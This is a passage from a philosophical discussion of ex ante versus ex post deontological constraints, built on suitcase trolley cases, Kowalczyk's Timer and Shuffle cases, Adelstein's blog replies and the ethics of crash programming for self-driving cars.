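Sequential Pareto compares a course of action only with other available ones. A conscientious ex ante deontologist will not push at 13:00, because she thinks pushing then would be wrong, so one might say that waiting and then pushing is not available to her. Kowalczyk replies that no external obstacle prevents her from doing it.

Gustafsson discusses the same objection in his argument against ex ante prioritarianism, the view that one should give extra weight to the people whose expected well-being is lowest. He calls a plan feasible if one can follow it while intending, at each step, to carry out the rest. A plan can be feasible even if the agent would not follow it, because we are assessing the very principles that lead her not to. Otherwise a theory could escape criticism by making its followers unwilling to carry out the plan.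 A further objection is that nobody can intend to do what they know they won't do. Gustafsson replies that such an intention may be irrational but still seems possible.

These are good replies to the claim that the agent *can't* push at 13:00, but she could say instead that she *may not*. Waiting and then pushing means killing A when that is no longer in everyone's interest. On her view, this killing is wrong, whereas pushing at 12:00 is permissible, so the two courses of action differ in more than the survivors' trauma. In defending sequential Pareto, Kowalczyk says that the outcomes in Case One are the same in every respect that a deontologist might care about, but this is much less obvious in Case Two.

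She could therefore restrict sequential Pareto to alternatives that contain no wrongful act, and Case Two would no longer violate it. But she would still have to justify the restriction to the people it affects, including the two survivors. Their suffering achieved only that the agent didn't know whom she was killing. It didn't help A, who is dead, and who at 12:00 had the same chance of dying whether the agent pushed then or an hour later. This is awkward for a view that relaxes constraints to do what is best for each person.

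The problem would disappear if she could bind herself, for example by setting the lever at 12:00 to topple the suitcase at 13:00 whatever she then wanted. Everyone would get the lower risk, and nobody would suffer the trauma. Gustafsson notes that this solution requires the options to include a way of binding oneself, and Case Two doesn't include one. The remaining possibility is that her decision at 12:00 could itself give her a reason to push at 13:00.

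### Keeping to the plan

Resolute choice means carrying out the plan that was best at the start, even if one would not choose it now. A resolute ex ante deontologist pushes to the end in Case One. In Case Two she waits until 13:00 and then pushes, although she can see A. The table compares her with the other two agents, again supposing that A is on the footbridge. In Case Two, the agent who doesn't look ahead waits because she intends to push later, but then refuses.

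| Version of ex ante deontology | Case One | Case Two |
|---|---|---|
| Without looking ahead | Starts and then stops. B and C die, and A suffers a trauma. | Waits and then refuses. B and C die. |
| Sophisticated | Walks away. B and C die. | Pushes at 12:00. A dies, and B and C suffer a trauma. |
| Resolute | Pushes to the end. A dies. | Waits and then pushes. A dies. |

The resolute agent avoids every needless trauma and has no reason to avoid information. As *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains, the philosopher Edward McClennen thought of resolute choice as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. In sophisticated choice, the selves don't cooperate, and each does what is best by its own standards, given what later selves will do. The paper questions whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible.

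The suitcase case also raises a moral difficulty. If I stick to a diet, I both give up the cake and get the benefit, but if the agent sticks to her plan at 13:00, A dies and B and C benefit. This is the kind of uncompensated sacrifice that Nozick thought constraints should prevent, so the agent has to explain why A's better odds at 12:00 make it acceptable.

Kowalczyk describes two things she might say. The first is that if she didn't push, everyone's prospects would have been worse, relative to what people knew at 12:00. The second is that she would be going back on a plan she had adopted. He focuses on the first because he finds the second objectionably inward-looking, and he treats Thomson's appeal to the workmen's odds in the early morning as a view of the first kind.

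Gustafsson thinks a view departs significantly from consequentialism if it lets what you should do depend on more than the consequences of the options still open to you. This shouldn't trouble defenders of constraints, who usually accept that promises and past consent affect what one may do. Kowalczyk's three objections to resolute ex ante deontology are instead about the role it gives to people's past prospects.

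#### Sensitivity to the distant past

Suppose that in 2020 you face Transparent Footbridge and can see who is in each suitcase, and that in 1990 you foresaw that you would one day face such a case involving A, B and C. If you did not foresee who would be where, pushing was in everyone's interest in 1990, and the resolute view implies that you should push now. If you also foresaw that A would be on the footbridge, pushing was never in everyone's interest, and you should not push. Kowalczyk finds it hard to believe that this detail of an old prediction could affect whether you should push.

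It would be less surprising if you had made a promise in 1990. One reader of the blog post imagines that a mad scientist has caught you and six friends and will randomly assign you roles in a trolley case. Five of you will be on one track, one on the other and one at the lever. Each of you has a 1/7 chance of death if the person at the lever pulls it, and a 5/7 chance otherwise. The reader thinks you should all commit to pulling it. Whoever ends up alone on the other track would then have agreed to the policy and could have benefited from it.

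But in that case it is the agreement that matters. In Kowalczyk's example, A, B and C have not promised or consented to anything, and they may never have heard of your prediction. His objection is therefore strong even for someone who thinks promises and past consent are important. It is also unclear whether consent would be enough. A person who has agreed to donate a kidney may still refuse on the day of the operation. The friend on the track might deserve criticism for going back on the agreement, but it doesn't obviously follow that the others may kill him.

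The post adds a case in which you can't remember whether you committed yourself to pushing. The victim will die painfully if you did and painlessly if you didn't. The resolute view implies that you should push only if you made the commitment, even though pushing is better for the victim if you didn't. This is less of a problem than it looks, because consent works the same way. A surgeon may perform a painful operation on a patient who has consented to it, but not a painless one on a patient who has refused. But the patient gives the consent, whereas you made the commitment on the victim's behalf.

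#### How far back to look

If past prospects matter, we need to know whether to consider the whole past or only part of it. Gustafsson raises the same question about a resolute version of ex ante prioritarianism. Suppose a coin toss determines whether Alice or Bob would get the larger share of an unequal division. After the toss, you can either give each of them 10 units of well-being or give 16 to the person the coin picked and 5 to the other. Someone who gives enough weight to the worse off will then choose 10 each. But before the toss, a plan to choose the unequal division however the coin landed would have given each of them an expected 10.5. A resolute agent follows that plan, and so judges the options by the expectations people had before the toss.

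Gustafsson asks why that moment should be special, since it comes first only because we started describing the case there. If we instead choose the first decision an agent ever faced, the agent might be Alice if the coin lands heads and Bob if it lands tails, and each might face a first decision only after the toss. Together they would then follow the worse plan. If we choose the beginning of time, it is unclear what anyone's expectations were, because many of us might never have existed.

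A similar difficulty arises in Case Two if another agent takes over at 13:00. If only your own past matters, your replacement may see A and refuse to push, so you again have a reason to push early. If the past prospects of the people in the suitcases matter regardless of who is acting, changing agents makes no difference, but then there is no obvious reason to ignore 1990.

Different past moments can also support opposite choices. Perhaps in 1990 everyone thought that nothing could stop the trolley, so pushing would only have added a death. Engineers then discovered that pushing would stop it, before anyone knew who would be where. Refraining would have been best for everyone before the discovery, and pushing would have been best for everyone just after it. Thomson's principle avoids this conflict because it applies only if nothing has changed except that we now know who the victim is. It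 still doesn't limit how long ago people's odds could have been favorable.

Promises don't raise these problems. To find out whether a promise binds you, you look for the promise, however old it is, and check who made it and to whom. You don't have to choose a moment from which to assess everyone's expectations. So accepting that promises matter doesn't commit you to thinking that past prospects matter.

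#### Losing confidence in the intuition

Many people accept constraints because it seems clearly wrong to push one person in front of a trolley to save two. On the resolute view, this intuition is unreliable, because there might have been a time when it was in everyone's interest that you push. Kowalczyk concludes that the view undermines much of its own support.

The blog post takes this further by arguing that a resolute ex ante deontologist should commit now to whatever consequentialism recommends in choices between killing and letting die, because this would supposedly improve everyone's prospects. The argument assumes that everyone is about equally likely to benefit. But Thomson's Beam Fitters, who always work alone, would lose, and so might healthy people. The reader who imagines the mad scientist makes a similar point about real cases, where the people who get sacrificed may have been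 more likely than others to end up in that position and so would not have agreed.

But the objection doesn't depend on such a sweeping policy. If three strangers are near a trolley line, the evidence available at some earlier time probably made each equally likely to end up on the footbridge. A resolute view that applies to times that early would permit, and even require, many of the killings that constraints are supposed to forbid. Restricting the view to times when someone had actually thought about the case would avoid this, but whether anyone had seems as irrelevant as the old prediction.

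A view that relied on promises or consent would avoid this problem. Nobody has agreed to anything in the ordinary footbridge case, so the intuition that you may not push would be as reliable as before. But nobody has agreed to anything in Case Two either. If only an agreement can justify pushing A at 13:00, the agent must refuse to push then, and she again faces the choice at 12:00 of whether to push before she knows.

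Another reader of the post defends constraints as commitments that help people coordinate and trust each other, a defense that need not rely on intuitions about trolleys. The author replies that following rules because of their good effects is a form of consequentialism. This defense would also give people little reason to keep constraints when they know an exception would be better for everyone.

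### Hare's and Setiya's views in the same cases

In Case One, Hare's view implies that you should start at 12:00 but may stop at 13:00, because he leaves you free to do either once you know who is on the footbridge. On Setiya's view, you may start at 12:00 but must stop at 13:00. Both views allow you to start and then stop, which violates sequential Pareto.

However, neither view requires this. A follower of Hare may push to the end, and a follower of Setiya may walk away at 12:00. Kowalczyk acknowledges this but thinks it is bad enough that the views allow the other course.

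Wu gives a reason to doubt that this fault is unique to them. Suppose you have no preference between coffee and tea, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change that. On Monday you can have coffee and a dollar or just tea, and on Tuesday you can have tea and a dollar or just coffee. Each day you may choose the drink without the dollar. If you do so both days, you get one coffee and one tea, when you could have had the same drinks and two dollars. So any view that allows options to be incommensurable faces this problem, even when nobody's life is at stake.

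Wu distinguishes judging each choice by its own effects from judging the whole sequence of choices. Insisting on both at once leads to contradictions, and perhaps only the second applies to the drinks. Hare could similarly say that you are free to do either in a transparent case you come upon for the first time, but should finish what you started in Case One. Setiya could say that since you must stop at 13:00, you shouldn't start. Case One is therefore a weaker objection to their views than to ex ante deontology, which, unless you look ahead, *requires* you to start and then stop.

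Case Two is harder for them. If you follow Hare and wait, you may or may not push at 13:00. Kowalczyk supposes that the three people are self-interested, know that you might or might not push, and know that your decision won't depend on whom you see. If you would decide by tossing a fair coin, waiting gives each of them a 1/2 chance of death, while pushing at 12:00 gives each a 1/3 chance of death and a 2/3 chance of surviving with a trauma. They will want you to push at 12:00, so Kowalczyk concludes that you arguably should.

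This depends on how likely you are to push later. If the probability is *q*, waiting gives each person a (2 − *q*)/3 chance of death. When *q* is 1, this is 1/3, the same as if you push at 12:00, and nobody suffers a trauma. Since Hare allows you to push at 13:00, you can avoid the problem by making it your policy to do so. But Hare suggested not intervening as a tiebreaker, which makes *q* equal to 0 and gives you the strongest reason to push early. That policy is therefore not "as good a tiebreaker as any". If Hare's followers adopt the better policy of pushing, they will push in both footbridge cases and no longer follow the constraint even as a tiebreaker.

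Hare anticipates objections about avoiding information. He argues that as you learn more about people, your options become harder to compare, so your better-informed self may not be the right person to advise you while you can still compare them. Kowalczyk grants that this could explain why you need not defer to your better-informed self, but he thinks it doesn't explain why you should prevent yourself from becoming better informed.

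Setiya's follower knows that she must not push at 13:00, so her choice at 12:00 resembles Opaque Footbridge with a small added downside. Presumably she may either push at 12:00 or wait. Setiya's view thus allows her to kill the person on the footbridge and traumatize the other two, but forbids her from waiting an hour and killing the same person without traumatizing anyone. It is hard to see how concern for people's autonomy could explain this, since nobody has more say at 12:00 than at 13:00.

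Resolute versions of both views avoid these results, but what they allow you to do to A in 2020 could still depend on what you foresaw in 1990. On Hare's version, you would have to push in a transparent case if pushing had once been in everyone's interest, and otherwise you could either push or not. On Setiya's version, you would be allowed to push only if pushing had once been in everyone's interest.

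Kowalczyk also uses these cases to revive the argument from Harsanyi's observer. The observer's ignorance is only imagined, but the agent in Case Two is really ignorant and later learns the facts herself. If she should push at 12:00 when that is her only chance, sequential Pareto rules out pushing early when she could wait and push later, and the objections to resolute choice rule out using her earlier ignorance to justify the later push. Kowalczyk concludes that if you should push in Opaque Footbridge, you should also push in Transparent Footbridge. An ex ante deontologist can still resist by denying that a plan containing a wrongful killing is a proper standard of comparison, but she must then accept that two people may suffer so that she doesn't find out whom she is killing.

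## The case against constraints that hold under ignorance, and the replies, 2022–2026

An ex post deontologist has no trouble with Case One or Case Two, because she refuses to push before everyone looks out of their suitcases and still refuses afterward. Nobody suffers a needless trauma, and she has no reason to avoid finding out who is where. But Kowalczyk argues that she too will harm someone for nothing in other cases with several decisions. His argument combines her refusal in Opaque Footbridge with one-person ex ante Pareto, which is much harder to reject than the unrestricted principle because it covers only choices in which just one person has anything at stake.

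### The cycle

Hare's buttons move A, B and C one at a time to a second track, where a falling suitcase stops the trolley. Kowalczyk compares four pairs of button combinations, supposing each time that you have to choose between just the two in the pair.

1. You should move A rather than nobody, because this halves A's risk of death and doesn't affect B or C.
2. You should move A and B rather than only A, because this halves B's risk and doesn't affect A or C.
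3. You should move all three rather than only A and B, because this halves C's risk and doesn't affect A or B.
4. You should move nobody rather than all three, because moving all three is like pushing the lever in Opaque Footbridge.

One-person ex ante Pareto supports the first three claims, and ex post deontology supports the fourth. Together the four claims form a cycle in which each combination ranks below another.

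These claims don't yet contradict each other, since each is about a choice between only two options. A defender of constraints can say that whether an act is wrong often depends on the alternatives. For example, you may stay outside a burning building, but if you go in, you shouldn't save one child when you could just as easily save two. Constraints also don't rank options from worst to best, so there is no obvious reason why their verdicts on different pairs of options should form a consistent ordering.

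But cyclic preferences can lose a person money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, where the letters stand for things one might own. Starting with A, this person trades it for C, then C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A, ending up with A again but less money.

Someone who saw this coming could refuse the first trade. Hare's argument has a similar weakness, since whether you should press the first button may depend on what you will press later. Kowalczyk therefore adapts a version that Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz designed in 2020 to work against people who look ahead.

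### The Timer Case

The tracks and suitcases are the same as before, but a timer now controls who moves to the second track. You can stop it at any of four times, or let it run out. If you stop it at 12:00, whoever survives will suffer a mild trauma.

| When you stop the timer | Who moves | A's risk of death | B's risk | C's risk | Chance that you kill someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
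| 12:30 | A, B and C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 13:00 | A and B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 13:30 | A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Never | Nobody | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

After 12:30, each further delay leaves one more person behind. This lets Kowalczyk work backwards from the end.

1. At 13:30, stopping the timer halves A's risk and affects nobody else. By one-person ex ante Pareto, you should stop it.
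2. At 13:00, you expect to act permissibly later as long as you have acted permissibly so far, so you expect to stop the timer at 13:30 if you don't stop it now. A will move either way, and stopping now also moves B. By one-person ex ante Pareto, you should stop now.
3. At 12:30, you likewise expect to stop at 13:00 if you wait. A and B will move either way, and stopping now also moves C. By the same principle, you should stop now.
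4. At 12:00, you expect to stop at 12:30 if you wait, which will move all three and kill one of them. More than one person now has something at stake, so one-person ex ante Pareto doesn't apply. The choice resembles Opaque Footbridge, so by ex post deontology you should stop now.

If you stop at 12:00, the two people on the first track die and the third suffers a trauma. If you had never touched the timer, the same two would still have died, but the third would have been unharmed. This violates sequential Pareto, and the constraint can't explain why, since neither course of action involves killing anyone.

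Kowalczyk assumes only that you expect to act permissibly in the future if you have done nothing wrong so far. Reasoning backwards often relies on the stronger assumption that people will choose correctly even at a point they could reach only by making a mistake. This assumption is doubtful, since someone who has gone wrong once may do so again. Kowalczyk supposes that waiting at 12:00 is permissible, shows that an ex post deontologist would then have to stop at once, and concludes that waiting was not permissible.

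### Refusing to help one person

The ex post deontologist's most direct reply is to reject one-person ex ante Pareto. At 13:30, for instance, she could let the timer run out and leave A with a 2/3 chance of death. She then faces Kowalczyk's charge of causal fetishism, because A is the only person her choice affects.

She could try to answer by giving every killing a fixed moral weight. If a killing counts as ten deaths, moving nobody has an expected badness of 2, moving A has 14/3, moving A and B has 22/3, and moving all three has 10. The cycle disappears, because each further move makes things worse. But the same weight would forbid an operation with a 1/3 chance of killing an unconscious patient who would otherwise have a 2/3 chance of dying, and few defenders of constraints would accept that.

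Alternatively, she could agree to help A alone but refuse to add C, because moving C makes it certain that she will kill someone. But the last column of the table shows that each move raises this probability by the same amount, from 0 to 1/3 for A, from 1/3 to 2/3 for B, and from 2/3 to 1 for C. She would need to explain why the last increase matters so much more than the others. C could also complain about keeping the higher risk only because of C's place in the timer's sequence, since a timer that listed C first would have left somebody else behind.

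Appealing to A's rights doesn't help her unless A has refused the move, because otherwise she is protecting A from something A would presumably ask for. So the charge seems fair against a constraint that applies even when nobody else could benefit from the killing.

### Doubting what you will do later

The ex post deontologist could instead question what she should expect herself to do. Suppose that at 13:00 she is only 99 percent sure that she would stop the timer at 13:30. If she waits, A's risk is slightly above 1/3, because she might let the timer run out. Stopping now would lower A's risk by 1/300 and halve B's. Because her choice affects both people's risks, one-person ex ante Pareto no longer applies.

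This reply depends on the exact wording of the principle. Someone who would halve B's risk if doing so made no difference to A should hardly refuse when it also helps A a little. Kowalczyk could extend the principle to cover such choices, but the argument would then need a somewhat stronger premise.

The step at 12:00 is easier to resist. Waiting does not itself kill anyone. The killing would happen at 12:30, and the previous step was supposed to show that the agent must stop the timer then. If so, she can wait at 12:00 knowing that she will later do only what she should. One person then dies instead of two, and the survivors suffer no trauma. She can deny that this case is like Opaque Footbridge, where she thinks killing someone would be wrong.

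But this answer leaves little of her constraint. She would refuse to push a lever, yet would give A, B and C the same prospects as the lever does if a timer offered two later options that she never takes. Anyone who wanted her to kill under ignorance could provide such a timer. She avoids the needless trauma only by allowing killings that ex post deontology is supposed to forbid.

### Keeping to a plan or accepting the loss

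A resolute agent could decide at 12:00 to move nobody and let the timer run out. She wouldn't traumatize anyone, but at 13:30 she would have to refuse to halve A's risk. If she planned to stop at 13:00, she would have to refuse C at 12:30. As Kowalczyk points out, a resolute ex post deontologist who avoids the trauma has to violate one-person ex ante Pareto at some point. The plan to move nobody also gives her little reason to refuse A. She adopted it because moving all three people was certain to kill someone, but by 13:30 she can move only A.

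She could also stop the timer at 12:00 and accept that morality sometimes requires a pointless loss. In Case Two, an ex ante deontologist could say that the better course involved a wrongful killing. In this case, the better course is never to stop the timer, and the only wrong in it is the failure to halve A's risk at 13:30. Stopping the timer at 12:00 also leaves A with a 2/3 risk of death, and traumatizes A if A survives. It is hard to see how she could justify doing that to avoid a later failure to help A.

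A better response is to adopt a narrower constraint that forbids only using people. As with Hare's buttons, moving all three people doesn't use anyone's body to save the others, so an agent with this constraint can stop the timer at 12:30. She doesn't accept the fourth claim in the cycle, so she can follow both one-person ex ante Pareto and sequential Pareto in the Timer Case and still refuse to push in Opaque Footbridge.

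Kowalczyk thinks the two cases should get the same verdict, but this doesn't show that someone who accepts the narrow constraint will end up harming people for nothing. His last case is a bigger threat to the narrow constraint, because it does involve using someone's body.

### The Shuffle Case

The Shuffle Case involves no uncertainty. Kowalczyk uses it against what he calls minimally Paretian deontology, which combines constraints with ex post Pareto. On this view, you may kill someone as a means if the actual outcome is best for everyone, which he defines as better for somebody and worse for nobody.

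Two people are on the track and the third is on the footbridge, and everyone knows who is where. A machine moves them on a known schedule, putting A on the footbridge first, then B, then C, then A again. On each hour, you can leave, which stops the machine and lets the trolley kill the two people then on the track. At half past each hour, you can push whoever is on the footbridge onto the track to stop the trolley. If you leave at 10:00, A will suffer a mild trauma.

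The table starts with your last decision and works backwards. "If you wait" gives the result of waiting and then following the view at your next decision.

| Time | Your option | If you take it | If you wait | What you should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:30 | Push C | C dies | B and C die | Push, since this saves B and C dies anyway |
| 12:00 | Leave, with C on the footbridge | A and B die | You kill C | Leave, because of the constraint |
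| 11:30 | Push B | B dies | A and B die | Push, since this saves A and B dies anyway |
| 11:00 | Leave, with B on the footbridge | A and C die | You kill B | Leave, because of the constraint |
| 10:30 | Push A | A dies | A and C die | Push, since this saves C and A dies anyway |
| 10:00 | Leave, with A on the footbridge | B and C die, and A suffers a trauma | You kill A | Leave, because of the constraint |

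You therefore leave at 10:00. B and C die and A is traumatized. If you had waited until the end without pushing anyone, B and C would still have died, but A would have been back on the footbridge and unharmed.

The harm to A can be severe. At 10:00, the constraint forbids waiting and then killing A as long as A would be worse off dead than harmed. So the view could require you to leave even if A would lose both legs as a result, although A would have kept them if you had stayed and done nothing. Since leaving only withdraws help, Kowalczyk classifies it as allowing harm rather than doing it.

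One weakness is that the verdict at 12:30 assumes that pushing is no worse for C. C dies either way, but if you push, C dies as a means of saving B. In Opaque Footbridge, such a death had to be more than twice as bad as an accidental one to cancel everyone's better odds. Here it need only be slightly worse, because C gets no better odds from the push. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog avoids this problem in *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases* by supposing that the push would give the victim a less painful death. Pushing C would then be better for both C and B.

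Another weakness is that killing A at 10:30 seems worse for nobody only because you would otherwise leave at 11:00 and let A and C die. But you don't have to leave, and A would live if you waited until the end. A can object that you can't justify killing someone by saying that you would otherwise abandon them.

This is a good objection to taking your own future choices as given, but comparing whole courses of action doesn't solve the problem. Waiting until the end is ruled out by the option of pushing C, which saves B. Pushing C is ruled out by the option of leaving at 12:00, and so on back to leaving at 10:00, which is ruled out by waiting until the end. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that every available course of action is wrong on this view. One could accept that such dilemmas exist, but it would be strange to face one here, when you have done nothing wrong and know all the facts.

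A defender of constraints can avoid both problems by rejecting ex post Pareto too. She never pushes anyone, so she can wait until the end without traumatizing A. But at 12:30 she lets B die rather than kill C, even though C is about to die anyway and would die less painfully if she pushed.

This is less absurd than it sounds. Many people think that a doctor may not cut out a dying patient's heart without consent, even if the patient has only minutes left and the heart would save someone else. They might say that the patient's body is not the doctor's to use. But C can be asked, and if C prefers the less painful death, it is hard to see what the constraint protects. The most defensible version would therefore allow the push if C agreed. It would still forbid using people without their permission, even when doing so is better for them, so its defenders could no longer say that it always serves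 those people's interests.

Kowalczyk takes the two cases to show that deontology, rather than consequentialism, fails to take individual people seriously. The charge is reasonable against defenders who base constraints on concern for what happens to each person, but weaker against those who base them on each person's authority over their own body. The latter still have to explain why that authority should matter so much when nobody has refused.

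### Undoing a push

No journal article answering the Timer Case or the Shuffle Case seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the direct discussion has taken place mainly on blogs. On 23 November 2024, Michael Huemer's newsletter carried a guest post by Matthew Adelstein, who defends utilitarianism under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog. Huemer rejects utilitarianism but doesn't appear to have published a reply.

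In the post *For Pushing Large Men Off Bridges*, Adelstein (2024) argues that if an act is wrong and you can undo it before it has any effects, you should. Suppose you have pushed a man off a bridge to save five people from a train. Before the train arrives, you can pull him back up, but then it will hit the five. Adelstein thinks that pulling him back would be wrong. It would follow that pushing him wasn't wrong.

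A defender of constraints can say that you should pull the man back. If he climbed off the track by himself, nobody would accuse him of killing the five, and by pulling him back you would only be helping him out of a danger you had put him in.

Adelstein anticipates this and changes the case. When the man falls, he also lands on a button that launches the five people to safety. Undoing the push would then require returning the man to the bridge and putting the five back on the track. This does seem wrong, especially if the train takes a century to arrive and the five have been safe, in comas, for 95 years.

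But the push has now moved five people out of danger, and putting them back in front of a train would be a further wrong against them. A surgeon who steals a kidney and transplants it acts wrongly, but he shouldn't then cut it out of the patient who received it. So we can accept that wrong acts should usually be undone, but not when undoing them means doing something terrible to someone else.

The simpler version is harder to answer when nobody knows who is where. Suppose you have toppled the suitcase in Opaque Footbridge and can still pull it back. Doing so would raise each person's risk of death from 1/3 to 2/3, so A, B and C would all want you to leave it on the track. An ex post deontologist who tells you to pull it back must override all three people's wishes again. If she tells you to leave it, she has to explain why the same prospects justify leaving it there but didn't justify toppling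 it.

Adelstein also argues that if it would be good for something to happen, you should do it. It would be good if a gust of wind blew the man off the bridge, so you should push him. Otherwise, he says, it could be bad to have a perfectly moral person in charge. He imagines such a person asleep on a swinging rope, whose tensed muscles will cause them to knock the man off the bridge. If they wake up, they will relax their muscles, and five people will die instead of one.

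This is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts a constraint. If there are things we may not do even to save lives, some people will die because others refuse to do them. Likewise, a judge who excludes illegally obtained evidence may free a guilty defendant whom a less scrupulous judge would have convicted. We can regret the result and still think the judge acted correctly.

### The 2026 essay and its critics

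Adelstein returned to the subject in May 2026 with *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, which explains Kowalczyk's cases and adds a more realistic one. Ten patients are in comas, and nine of them have a fatal disease. A medicine will cure the nine but kill the tenth, who doesn't have it, and the doctor can't tell which patient that is. Adelstein thinks the doctor should treat all ten, and that an ex post deontologist will struggle to explain how this differs from pushing the suitcase.

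The nine don't need the healthy patient's death, since the medicine would cure them even if that patient weren't there. A constraint against using people therefore permits the treatment. But the case is a serious problem for a constraint against all killing. It has the same structure as Hare's button case, without the machinery. Each dose affects only the patient who takes it and lowers that patient's risk of death from 9/10 to 1/10, but the ten doses together are certain to kill someone. Refusing to treat the patients because of that certainty would be very hard to defend.

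*The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* gives another case, aimed at people who accept the treatment but not the push. A train is about to dump toxic sludge on five people, and a sixth person is on a bridge above. You have three options.

1. You can push the sixth person, so that the sludge lands on that person instead. The sixth dies painlessly and the five live.
2. You can let the sludge fall on the five. Everyone will then lose their memory, so that nobody knows who needs treatment. You can give all six a medicine that saves the five and kills the sixth painfully.
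3. You can do nothing, and the five die.

The same person dies whether one pushes or gives the medicine, but the push is painless, so pushing seems better than giving the medicine. Giving the medicine seems better than doing nothing, but under the constraint, doing nothing is better than pushing. These rankings form another cycle, which arises even for someone who objects only to using people.

She could deny that she may choose the second option now, while she knows who is healthy. Someone who plans to give the medicine after everyone has forgotten is planning to kill a particular person, like a commander who hides the loading records of his planes to avoid knowing whom he is sending to die. This is a plausible reply to the initial choice. But once everyone has lost their memory, the medicine will lower each person's risk from 5/6 to 1/6. If she refuses to give it because of what she used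 to know, whether they are treated depends on a past that nobody can remember.

Adelstein also asks ex ante deontologists how much you must know about someone before you may no longer push them. He borrows Hare's image of an ear sticking out of a crack in the suitcase on the footbridge. He then imagines that you know the names of six people near the track but not who is on the bridge, and you run up and push with your eyes closed. It would be odd if closing your eyes made the killing permissible. An ex post deontologist can agree, since her verdict doesn't depend on what you can see.

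Some comments on *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases* raise serious objections. One reader says that making people worse off in expectation is "just the core claim of deontology restated". This is a fair response to Opaque Footbridge, where ex post deontologists knowingly accept worse prospects for everyone, but it doesn't answer the Timer Case. There, stopping at 12:00 leaves someone worse off than never stopping would, even though neither course involves a killing.

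A reader of the LessWrong version of *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases* denies that pushing is better for everyone, because it is worse for the person in the suitcase you push. This is a simpler form of Mahtani's point, and it challenges any argument that relies on people's prospects. But it does not answer the Shuffle Case, where everyone knows who is in every position. The same reader says that the only person you may sacrifice without consent is yourself, so you should jump onto the track. Another reader replies that jumping isn't one of the options.

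Other readers of *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases* reject such cases altogether. One says that the cases require a kind of knowledge that nobody ever has. This reader imagines a button that kills a random stranger and gives a billion dollars to effective charities, and asks how you would know that the button did this and why you couldn't remove the part that kills people. A second reader answers that the cases isolate one feature of a moral view, and that the same problem may be present in ordinary life but harder to see.

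The medicine case supports this answer, since doctors and public health officials do give treatments that harm an unknown few. The complaint is more convincing about the Timer Case, which requires a series of precisely linked risks and an agent who can predict her own choices. Someone could reasonably keep following a rule against killing without knowing what to say about that case. This is a reason to trust the rule in familiar situations, but it doesn't settle whether the rule is correct when everyone's prospects would be better without it.

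One reader of *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases* asks people to argue for the view they recommend instead of listing the failures of its rivals. This is a fair challenge to Kowalczyk too, because he reaches permissivism by eliminating the alternatives. Permissivism avoids the cycles, but it requires you to kill A in Transparent Footbridge while A begs you not to. Someone who is surer that this killing is wrong than that one-person ex ante Pareto has no exceptions can instead conclude that the principle has exceptions, even if they can't yet identify them.

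## Automated systems that decide before the affected people are known

People who program automated cars face a choice fairly close to the one in the suitcase cases, despite the complaint that nobody ever has to make such a choice. They decide how a car will behave in an unavoidable crash long before anyone knows who will be in the car or in front of it. If the car can hit either one person or two, a rule of hitting as few people as possible may seem to be in everyone's interest when the programmers write it.

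### Programming for crashes

*Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin 2016) considers programming self-driving cars to weigh potential victims against each other to minimize the number and severity of injuries. It discusses who should make this decision and whether the rule is fair, uses the victims as instruments, puts some groups at greater risk, or creates bad incentives.

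The answers to the last two questions affect whether the rule is good for everyone. If it raises the risk for some group, members of that group can object in advance. Incentives matter because they can change the odds later. Suppose a car has to hit one of two cyclists and picks the one wearing a helmet, who will probably be hurt less. Cyclists then have less reason to wear helmets, just as Singer thought a survival lottery would give people less reason to look after their hearts.

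The worry about using people is less serious. A car that swerves into one person to avoid two doesn't use that person to save the two, who would be just as safe if that person had not been there. The case therefore resembles Thomson's bystander at the switch more than the footbridge case. Someone whose only constraint is against using people can accept programming the car to swerve and still refuse to push in Opaque Footbridge.

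Nida-Rümelin also spoke to a commission that the German transport minister appointed to draw up ethical guidelines. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and car executives. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) began its report with a 2006 ruling of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked planes. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would reduce them to mere instruments.

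The Commission thought crash programming was different because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. Programming that minimizes their number could be justified if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". It would then also have been in the interest of the people it later sacrificed, before anyone could identify them. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

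This is very close to Thomson's argument about the workmen in the early morning. But the Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classified killing by automated vehicles as wrong without exception. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but added in the same rule that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

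One can reconcile these statements by separating the decision to install a system from what the system later does. The Commission used airbags to explain this. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimize such risks. The comparison is weak because an airbag that kills someone in this way has malfunctioned, whereas a car that swerves into one pedestrian to spare two has done what its programmers intended. Vaccination is also a poor match, because a person harmed by a vaccine received it partly for their own protection. Airbags and vaccination are both closer to Frick's vaccines than to a choice between one life and two.

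The Commission was also cautious because it doubted that anyone could turn courts' judgments about particular emergencies into general rules for software. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may later find that the driver was not culpable, given the emergency. Programmers are not in an emergency when they write the code, so they have less claim to be excused.

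The Commission thought it seemed reasonable to require the action that saves the most lives when several people are under immediate threat and the only question is how many to save, but its members did not reach a consensus and recommended further study. Their disagreement is about the central case, since a car that will hit somebody whatever it does has usually put both possible victims in danger.

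### When a rule is good for everyone

A rule saves a person if she would die without it and live with it, and sacrifices her if she would live without it and die with it. Let *s* be her chance of being saved and *k* her chance of being sacrificed. The rule changes her risk of death by *k* − *s*, so she gains only if *s* is greater than *k*. In Opaque Footbridge, *s* is 2/3 and *k* is 1/3 for each person.

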